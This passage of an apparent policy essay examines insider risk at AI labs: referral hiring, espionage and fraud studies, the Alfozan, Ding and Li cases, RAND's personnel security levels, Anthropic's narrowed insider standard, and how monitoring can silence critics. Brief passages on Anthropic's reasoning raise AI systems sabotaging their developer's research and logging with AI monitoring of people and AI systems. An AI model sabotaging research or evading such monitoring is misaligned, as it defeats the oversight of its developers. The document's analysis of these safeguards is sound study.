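People who see warning signs can also stay silent out of solidarity. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and talked to fellow union members about holy war. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. Authorities in Yemen later arrested Mobley over alleged links to al-Qaeda, although Bunn and Sagan do not mention him doing any harm at the plants.

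In one set of computer sabotage cases, 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague before they attacked. The figure leaves out harmless employees who also worried somebody, so it could overstate how well colleagues detect saboteurs.

Employers may also be too quick to dismiss the possibility that insiders will work together. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which no respondent rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks. A similar share of the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon collection colluded with another insider.

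Criminals can coerce two insiders and so defeat a safeguard that depends on them both, whether or not the two know each other. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the managers to help, and left with £26 million.

The most troubling cases for an AI lab that hires for commitment to safety may be insiders who thought they were serving a good cause. Bunn and Sagan accept the evidence that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He seems to have wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which would also have helped his own work on a vaccine. At the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system to draw attention to weak security. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe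 might likewise stage a smaller disaster as a warning. Screening candidates for deep concern about AI in a culture interview would not exclude such a person, and might favour them.

### Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Economists can avoid some of the problems of relying on famous cases by comparing thousands of firms, including those where nobody broke the law. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that companies where the chief executive had appointed many of the top executives and directors were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught.

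Public records contain only the frauds that somebody discovered, so commission and detection are hard to measure separately. Suppose 6 per cent of firms with independent executives commit fraud and investigators catch half of them, while 10 per cent of firms run by the chief executive's appointees commit fraud and investigators catch 30 per cent of those. Each group would have fraud on record at 3 per cent of its firms, so a simple count would show no difference. Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of detection. Their method requires assumptions about which features of a firm affect each, so the results are less certain than a direct count of all frauds would be.

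Causation may also run the other way, with a dishonest chief executive appointing allies in order to commit fraud. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the researchers' summary of the study, still suggests three ways such ties help: appointees make a fraud easier to coordinate, delay its detection and protect the chief executive's job afterwards. When a fraud came to light, a chief executive who had appointed all four other top executives was 30 per cent less likely to lose the job than one who had appointed none of them, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013).

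Ties through past employment, education or social clubs had no significant effect on fraud. The danger seems to come from people owing their jobs to the person they are supposed to check. Most referrals create a weaker obligation, since the referrer usually cannot fire the recruit. The risk is more similar when a lab's founder brings in a former colleague to lead safety, and that person must then tell the founder that a model is too dangerous to release.

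*CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Kedia and Prabhala, 2010) found that social ties do matter, but that their effect depends on the kind of tie. It used enforcement actions by the US financial regulator from 2000 to 2006. Fraud was more likely where chief executives and directors had connections from university or other settings outside business, but less likely where they had previously worked for the same employer. One explanation is that former colleagues have seen each other work, while former classmates mainly know that they like each other. This would favour a referral from a former colleague over one from a friend.

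The two studies' results on ties from past employment conflict, so neither result is secure. In both, the origin of a tie matters more than the number of ties. Independent oversight may matter as well. Khanna and colleagues found that an independent audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, counteracted the effect of the chief executive's appointments, while other monitoring inside and outside the firm seemed rather ineffective.

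### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) examined whether dishonest colleagues make each other more dishonest. They combined the employment histories of American financial advisers with records of their misconduct, such as customer complaints that led to large settlements.

If advisers with bad records tend to work together, they may have influenced each other, or a lax firm may have hired them all. Dimmock and colleagues separated these explanations by studying mergers. When two advisory firms merge, their advisers get new colleagues they did not choose. One branch might gain a colleague with a history of misconduct while another branch of the same firm gains only people with clean records. Comparing these branches removes the effects of the merger and the firm's new management.

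Advisers who gained a new colleague with a history of misconduct were 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct themselves. The researchers calculated that each case leads, through colleagues' influence, to a further 0.59 cases. This is the total if each case leads directly to 0.37 more, those lead to another 0.14, and so on.

The influence was nearly twice as strong between advisers of the same ethnicity. Referrers and their recruits are often alike, so a dishonest referrer may influence a recruit more easily than they could influence a stranger, even if the recruit started out as honest as anyone else.

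The mergers give much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the espionage records do. But the study deliberately excludes the effect of people choosing their colleagues, so it cannot show whether dishonest advisers recommend dishonest friends. The 37 per cent increase is also well below the fourfold threshold for linked colleagues. Financial misconduct is much more common than espionage, and an adviser can learn from a colleague to treat selling unsuitable products as normal, whereas nobody copies a model's weights for a foreign government by gradually slipping into bad habits. The result probably applies better to everyday rule-breaking that weakens a lab's security, such as sharing passwords or leaving access open after a project ends.

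### Harmless friends and undetected insiders

*New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, a report by the country's security service (NZSIS), notes that very few employees ever become an insider threat. Nearly all employees are therefore harmless, whether or not they got the job through a friend. To find out whether referrals affect the risk, researchers would need to know what share of insider threats, and of their harmless colleagues, were hired through friends.

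None of these case collections compares how harmful insiders and other workers were hired. If 40 of 100 harmful insiders had been hired through referrals, referral hiring would look dangerous in a list of cases, even though that share is typical of workers in general. Security agencies could make the comparison with files they already hold. They could match each insider from past cases with several colleagues hired for similar work in the same year, then compare what share of each group already had a friend at the organization when hired.

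Relatives and friends have also helped to expose insiders. Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than twenty years. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor that someone should investigate Hanssen. Nobody did, and Hanssen could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under suspicion. In another case in Herbig's study, a former sailor named Hassan Abujihaad panicked when he heard about the arrest of a man to whom he had leaked the Navy's plans. His roommate, later arrested over a separate plot, described the reaction to investigators, which helped lead them to Abujihaad.

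The records cover only people who were caught, so they could overstate or understate the danger of groups. A group has more members who can make a mistake or confess, and the discovery of one exposes the others, as Burgess's flight exposed Philby. A lone spy leaves fewer leads, so groups may be overrepresented in the records. But friends can also cover for each other. If loyal subordinates make corporate fraud harder to detect, loyal friends may do the same for theft or sabotage, and the best-protected groups may never appear in the records.

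The evidence for screening out has a similar gap. When a referrer quietly decides not to recommend a dishonest friend, no crime follows and nobody records the decision. Collections of past insider cases therefore include only the people screening missed. The Philby and Montes cases show that vouching can fail, but not how often. CPNI's study does point to a limit on what screening could achieve even at its best, because so few of the insiders it examined intended harm when they joined.

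The records support the view that referrals concentrate insider risk more than the view that they screen it out. Friends and relatives recruited about one in seven of the American spies, roughly a tenth of malicious insiders had an accomplice at work, and the merger study shows that colleagues' influence can cause misconduct. But this evidence is about personal ties in general, and in most of these cases the employer had not hired one person on the other's recommendation. Ties formed at work or within a family could do the same damage at a lab that accepted no referrals.

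The findings should apply best to AI labs where the mechanism is the same, for example when two friends trust each other, share a grievance and both have access. The exact proportions are much less likely to apply. Many of the spies belonged to armed forces or intelligence agencies that had vetted them, and foreign governments had spent decades learning how to approach such people. Lab staff are newer targets, and many knew each other from universities, fellowships or earlier employers before they became colleagues. An outsider who recruited one of them might therefore find it easier to reach the next, including at a rival lab.

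## Insider cases at AI companies

Prosecutors and employers have publicly accused only a few people of misusing their access at an AI company. Three prominent cases come from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The public record doesn't show how the company found the employee in any of these cases, or whether a colleague recommended them, so even the most relevant cases provide almost no evidence about referral hiring.

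### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had installed it about two days earlier. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

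Former colleagues could have confirmed much of Alfozan's career. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley and spent five years at Meta, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). He then joined a start-up that had been through Y Combinator, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). Sam Altman used to run Y Combinator, but thousands of companies have passed through it, so that connection is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew or recommended him.

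Alfozan's job authorized him to enter the building but not the conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI alleges that he asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where OpenAI's leaders met, and that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Tighter controls on code would not have stopped someone from recording meetings with a microphone hidden behind a television.

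OpenAI's specialists found the recorder during a sweep of the room, and the company says it used its models to help identify who planted it. There is no public report that a colleague had warned the company first.

According to the FBI, a camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October, after the recorder was gone. Some later reports give this as the date he planted it. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. Forlini describes Alfozan's return to the conference room as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI restricted his access and put him on leave before his arrest, but it is unclear whether it had done so, or had identified him, by 5 October.

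The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He, his wife and his baby son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. As of 14 October, no plea had been reported, and prosecutors had not publicly alleged a motive or that any foreign government had directed him, according to Constantin (2026) in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that his lawyer had used those words about the allegations.

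### Alfozan's bail and his Saudi contacts

Prosecutors have since emphasised his contacts in Saudi Arabia, mainly to argue that he might flee. They allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to return for a job on an AI project. In May 2026 the family member wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", according to court papers described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

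The messages, if genuine, would have given OpenAI a reason to ask questions, but considering a job in one's home country is not a crime. If they ran throughout 2025, as prosecutors allege, they began before he joined OpenAI that July. A friend from Meta who recommended him could still have been sincere and unaware of them.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. He was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate offering to pay the whole bond, whatever the amount. Prosecutors also pointed out that a Saudi military official had booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife and son after the arrest. The defence replied that the official was related to her by marriage and that she had left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal. On 6 November, Alfozan pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting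 oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

On 24 November, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail decision left open whether Alfozan had planted the recorder. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that this wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

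Three long-term friends guaranteed half of the engineer's bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). They took a greater risk than most people who recommend a friend for a job, since they could lose a lot of money if he fled. Their guarantee shows only that they expect him to appear in court, and they may know nothing about what happened at OpenAI.

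Prosecutors asked the court the next day to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Focal News, a little-known local source, reports in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) that prosecutors now allege investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, along with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If prosecutors can prove this, the case would involve far more than one recorder left in place for two days.

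### Linwei Ding at Google

In the Google case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Each economic espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

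Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about its chips and systems to a personal account. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. During that time he discussed a senior job with a Beijing start-up and founded his own AI company in China.

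The thefts began about three years after Ding joined in 2019. This fits the British insider study, which found that few insiders had taken their jobs intending to do harm. If a friend had recommended Ding for the job, the friend might have accurately described him as he was then.

In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google accepted this explanation. Ding was already running his own company, but Google searched his earlier activity only after learning that he had appeared as the company's head at an investor event in Beijing.

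According to the indictment, another employee also scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building while he was in China, making it appear that he was at work. The colleague may have thought this was a harmless favour. Whether the two knew each other before Google hired them is not public, but the incident shows that friendship between employees can weaken a security check even if only one of them is stealing.

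### Xuechen Li and the dispute between xAI and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he helped train the Grok models. In summer 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI sued him that August, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning. The company said it found the copying in a routine review of security logs, and that he later admitted to its representatives, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files.

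In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor while xAI tried to recover its information. Judges can issue such orders to prevent harm before hearing the full evidence, so the order is not a finding that Li stole trade secrets.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. It claimed that one OpenAI recruiter had been in touch with both Li and another engineer whom it accused of taking code. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. In February 2026, Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to submit a revised one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take secrets or that they used any after joining it.

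If two recruits from the same employer both took files, correlated risk is only one possible explanation. A company that loses several people to one rival has a reason to search all their laptops, so it will find more copied files than it would among people who leave separately. It also has a commercial reason to describe ordinary departures as theft. Recruits who share a recruiter may not know each other, let alone have recommended one another.

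### Comparing the three cases

The table covers the three individuals. Both "alleged" entries are disputed or unproved.

| | Alfozan (OpenAI) | Ding (Google) | Li (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company found him | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Whether anyone vouched for him | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Access | The building, but not the executive conference room | Confidential files on AI data centres | Confidential work on Grok |
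| Conduct | Alleged: secretly recording meetings | Proved at trial: stealing trade secrets and economic espionage | Alleged: copying confidential files |
| Detection | Sweep for listening devices | Monitoring of uploads, then a search of past activity | Review of security logs |
| Legal position | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors asked on 25 November 2026 to revoke bail | Conviction in January 2026 | Civil suit; temporary order in September 2025 |

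In all three cases, the company's technical checks produced the first known evidence. This suggests that labs should not rely on colleagues to notice trouble. But cases that start with a colleague's suspicion may be less likely to become public, because an employer without a recording or a log may just ask the person to leave.

Information about hiring is probably missing because prosecutors don't need to prove who recommended a defendant, and a company would gain little by announcing that one of its own managers had. Without that information, these cases can't support a conclusion for or against referrals.

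### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking. His case differs from the other three because he and OpenAI disagree about whether he was wrong to share information. How OpenAI came to hire him is not public either.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He first shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, then sent it to board members after a security incident. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

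The alleged leak involved a different document, about how to prepare for very advanced AI. Aschenbrenner said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that sharing ideas like this was normal at OpenAI. The company objected that a passage about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028 was confidential. He also said OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

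OpenAI's spokesperson said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security. OpenAI can reasonably argue that employees can't each decide which internal documents are safe to share externally. But if Aschenbrenner's account is complete, OpenAI also dismissed him for a common practice soon after he embarrassed its leaders.

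Both explanations could be partly true, since an employer may strictly enforce a rule only against people it finds difficult. It would help to know whether other OpenAI staff shared similar documents and kept their jobs, but that is not public. Former and current employees later told Reuters about security lapses, which makes his warning more plausible but does not show why OpenAI dismissed him.

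Researchers studying hiring for commitment to safety could classify Aschenbrenner as an insider who leaked, which would make such hiring look slightly more dangerous, or as a dissenter, which would make his dismissal evidence that OpenAI had lost a critic. A fair count would need to record the security memo separately from the document he sent outside the company, because he says he shared the memo only with colleagues, company leaders and board members.

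### Too few cases for a rate

Three cases would be too few to compare the risk from referral hires with that from other staff, even if the companies revealed how they hired Alfozan, Ding and Li. Suppose all three men were guilty, 40 per cent of staff at each company were referral hires, and referral hires were as risky as everyone else. There would still be a 22 per cent chance that none of the three was a referral hire (0.6³) and a 6 per cent chance that all were (0.4³).

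Suppose referrals halve the risk. Referral hires would then make up 25 per cent of harmful insiders, compared with 40 per cent if referrals made no difference. Researchers would need about 80 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. They would also need to know the real share of staff hired through referrals.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Ding and Li attracted attention around the time they left, when employers often look closely at what someone has copied. Like the older records, these cases exclude insiders who were never caught. The accused may be innocent, in which case counting them as harmful would make the estimate less accurate.

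Hiring records are missing for Alfozan, who is Saudi, and Ding, who is Chinese, and their nationalities are not evidence of how they got their jobs. A Saudi or an American engineer might join a lab through a friend from Meta, a recruiter's message or an advert. Nationality would not be a useful test of risk either. If a lab had 2,000 foreign employees and two of them were harmful, suspecting the whole group would mean wrongly suspecting 1,998 people.

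Nationality may also affect which cases come to light. The Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted in the Alfozan case, and investigators may look harder at a suspect when a foreign state could benefit. Employees tend to refer people of their own ethnicity, as the truckers did. Comparing insiders by nationality could therefore confuse the effects of referrals, foreign pressure and investigators' attention. Only the labs' hiring records could show which of the accused were referred by an employee.

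## Expert guidance on vetting and on protecting dissent

Few cases of insider harm at AI companies are public, so labs that want to prevent it rely largely on specialists' judgement. The most detailed guidance comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab could protect the techniques and know-how that make its AI systems better or cheaper to build. A lab can keep model weights on guarded servers, but researchers carry these insights in their heads. An employee could reveal a valuable training method in a short conversation without realising it was secret.

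### How RAND gathered its ratings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and held follow-up interviews with eight experts. Participants answered yes or no on whether attackers at five levels of ability could carry out each kind of attack, and whether defences could reduce the danger. The researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the two scores to find where the proposed defences looked too weak or too strong. They then revised the defences and asked for more comments, including from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

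The ratings are judgements about what ought to work. Nobody compared thefts at labs with and without a given measure, so the ratings cannot show how much harm any measure prevents.

They also depend on whom RAND invited. Security engineering and security leadership had four participants each, and three people knew about attacks that manipulate or recruit staff. AI research and AI safety had one each, and the list of specialities includes neither organisational psychology nor employment law. This group was probably better at judging how a spy would approach a researcher than how researchers would react to being watched.

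The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and foreign intelligence operations were among the main dangers. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Most people on both sides accepted that the danger was real and that strong security would do some damage. Whether the strictest measures are worthwhile therefore depends on how valuable a lab's secrets are, which RAND left for each lab to decide.

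### Personnel measures at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the main measures that concern staff.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main personnel measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that cover algorithmic insights |
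| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Whistleblower reporting and protection, security training, a formal exit process |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new hires in sensitive roles, software that flags unusual behaviour, spot checks |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Reporting of relationships that could lead to coercion, enforced leave, job rotation, travel limits |
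| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on insights, possibly living on site |

RAND places whistleblower protection at level 2, among measures it considers cheap for the security they provide. The protection is meant to let staff report security problems, including abuses by colleagues, without fear of reprisal. A lab could meet that standard and still punish someone for objecting to a model's release.

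Screening new hires can only find risks that exist when they are hired. In the British study of insiders, only 6 per cent had taken the job in order to do harm, so measures that continue after hiring could catch many more cases. Enforced leave is one of the fairer measures because it applies to everyone in a sensitive role, whether or not they are under suspicion. A colleague does the job while the employee is away and may notice something the employee was hiding. Software that flags unusual behaviour is more of a problem because harmful insiders are so rare that most of its alerts will concern innocent people.

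RAND also considers applicants whom an intelligence service has already trained as operatives. They may pass a background check and have a friend's sincere recommendation. At level 4, the main defence is to divide information so that no employee can access all of it. Clearance at level 5 is a more direct defence, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it imperfect.

The personnel measures they add apply equally to referral hires and other hires. A lab that followed the guidance would screen a friend of the chief scientist as carefully as a stranger applying for the same job, so a referral would not replace vetting.

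### Matching checks to access

Level 5 would restrict some insights to people with clearance from a single country and rule out routinely sharing them with foreign staff. That would exclude much of the field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

The article proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access would allow. For most employees, a lab would only check their immigration status and official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The most thorough checks would apply to the few people who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards. For them, a lab could adapt the criteria for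 US security clearances, which include foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and repeat the checks during employment.

Graduated vetting has precedents in government vetting and in the rules for companies that handle military technology. Under one of those rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access, and employers must consider conduct such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. Just Security cites these precedents as evidence that graduated vetting is workable, but does not report whether companies that use it suffer fewer thefts.

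In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took a much blunter approach, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

About a week before that order, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. It listed help with personnel vetting as one form of assistance. An earlier RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), had similarly listed wider access to government vetting as one way companies and the state could cooperate voluntarily.

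Government help could be valuable because intelligence agencies know things about foreign recruiters that a lab cannot find out. It could also avoid the requirements of the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. Under the Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the candidate's written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report.

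Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these disclosure rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the rules for a small set of sensitive jobs.

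Both solutions would remove a useful protection, because candidates who cannot see a report cannot point out that it describes somebody with the same name. Most people who fail a check for spies are innocent, so a lab that relied on secret recommendations would need another way for candidates to challenge mistakes, such as an independent reviewer with clearance to read the file.

The California law protects candidates from secret inquiries, but it may also give labs a reason to rely more on informal vouching through personal networks. A recruiter who calls a candidate's friends is presumably not commissioning an outside report, so the call would involve less paperwork than a professional investigation.

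### Anthropic's narrower insider standard

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard, which was meant to protect model weights from theft, had previously excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The standard therefore no longer had to protect against the employees best placed to steal a model.

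Anthropic made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) identifies Opus 4 as the first model the company deployed under the standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has worked with the company, said the change might significantly reduce the required security. Anthropic (2026) describes it in the policy's change log as a minor revision to a footnote.

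Anthropic explained its decision by pointing to the two harms that the standard was meant to prevent. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. It thought the small number of employees who could steal a model made little difference. The second was that AI systems doing research inside the company might sabotage it, which would not require anyone to steal weights.

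The second argument is fairly convincing, because stopping a human thief would do little to stop an AI system from sabotaging its own developer. The first is weaker, because an insider who published the weights online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the danger Anthropic described. The argument therefore depends on such a leak being much less likely than a successful trick, and Anthropic published no estimate of either. It did promise to keep improving its protections against insiders, so the exclusion does not mean that it had none.

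Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's plans for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. These include keeping logs of all critical AI-development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally.

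### How security can silence critics

Logs of all development work would help to catch a thief, but they could also discourage employees from writing down their doubts. At RAND's level 4, a security team also combines records of building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Employees organising an open letter would hold unusual meetings and exchange many messages about them, and they could not be sure that the security team had no interest in the letter.

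Dividing information among teams can leave critics uninformed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical lab where a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no divisions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, the recipe team's leader gives her a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a monitored channel and triggers an alert because it is the first transfer between the two teams. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe.

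Suppose a safety researcher suspected that the recipe made models harder to control. She would have to rely on a summary written by the people whose work she doubted. If she then asked several other teams about their methods, her requests would match the pattern that RAND wants monitoring to detect, because a spy would also ask many teams for material. A lab could reduce this problem by giving a few safety reviewers wide access and vetting them as thoroughly as the people who handle model weights.

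Anthropic has a partial remedy. It promises to share its full reports on the risks of its models with at least 200 employees, which would be 8 per cent of a company of 2,500, and lightly edited versions with all staff who have regular clearance. These readers could challenge the company's conclusions, but the reports may not contain every fact a critic would want to check.

Security staff may also treat unhappiness as a warning sign. RAND names disgruntled employees among the attackers that level 3 should stop, and the British insider study found disaffection in many of its cases. A researcher who has argued for months that a lab is being reckless will often look disgruntled. But watching unhappy staff could miss most malicious insiders, because few of those in Carnegie Mellon University's collection showed signs of disgruntlement.

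Monitoring unhappy employees would also mean watching many harmless people. If one in 1,000 contented employees were harmful, and unhappy employees were three times as likely to be, 997 of every 1,000 unhappy employees would still be harmless. Investigating people for being unhappy would teach everyone else to hide their unhappiness. A lab would do better to look for conduct such as copying files in bulk, which is more directly linked to harm and does not depend on anyone's opinions.

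### Supportive employers

Moore and colleagues, another group at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016) that organisations whose staff felt better supported tended to have fewer insider incidents. Feeling supported meant believing that their employer valued their work and cared about their wellbeing.

If support does reduce harm, security and dissent conflict less than the monitoring measures suggest. An employer that listens to complaints would hear more criticism and also leave staff with fewer grievances to act on. This fits the British study's findings on unresolved grievances.

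However, Moore and colleagues' research was exploratory and found only a correlation. An employer that has suffered a theft may become more suspicious and less supportive, which would produce the same pattern. Or good managers might both support their staff and run better security. Support from her employer would probably have had little effect on Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba because she opposed American foreign policy.

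### Legal protection for people who speak up

A supportive employer can change, so staff may also want legal protection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken this law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

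SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public, so it would not have covered Jacob Coxon's public warning about AI companies. Nor does it address milder disagreement, such as a colleague saying in a meeting that a test was too easy, which makes up most dissent.

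Company policies can go further than the law. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one board member must receive it. The company also promises that its agreements with employees, candidates and former employees will not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach before they report it.

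These channels work best for an employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules. Someone who thinks the rules are too weak may have no breach to report. The company can also rewrite its policy with its board's approval.

Stronger protection might need a regulator. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to sketch three systems for AI. They list whistleblower protection only in the system that the government would enforce on all high-risk developers. They expect that system to achieve the most security but also to burden companies the most. This is a judgement, like the security levels, though it draws on systems that other industries have used.

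### Changes to hiring

None of these protections helps people a lab never hires. The table lists five changes a lab could make to how it hires and assigns staff, and separates what researchers have tested from what other evidence only suggests.

| Change | Tested result | Inferred benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | Better prediction of job performance | Less favour for people who resemble the interviewer |
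| Keeping referrers out of the assessment | None found | Less favouritism towards friends |
| Asking staff for a different kind of referral | Men in Malawi found qualified women when asked to | Staff could find qualified critics |
| Opening other entry routes | None found for viewpoint diversity | A wider range of views |
| Not pairing referrers with their recruits as approvers | None found | Less chance that both approvers are harmful |

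Structured interviews have the strongest evidence. In these, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a written guide. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined decades of research on hiring methods. They estimated an average correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These correlations mean that scores from structured interviews account for about 18 per cent of the variation in workers' performance, compared with about 4 per cent for scores from unstructured interviews.

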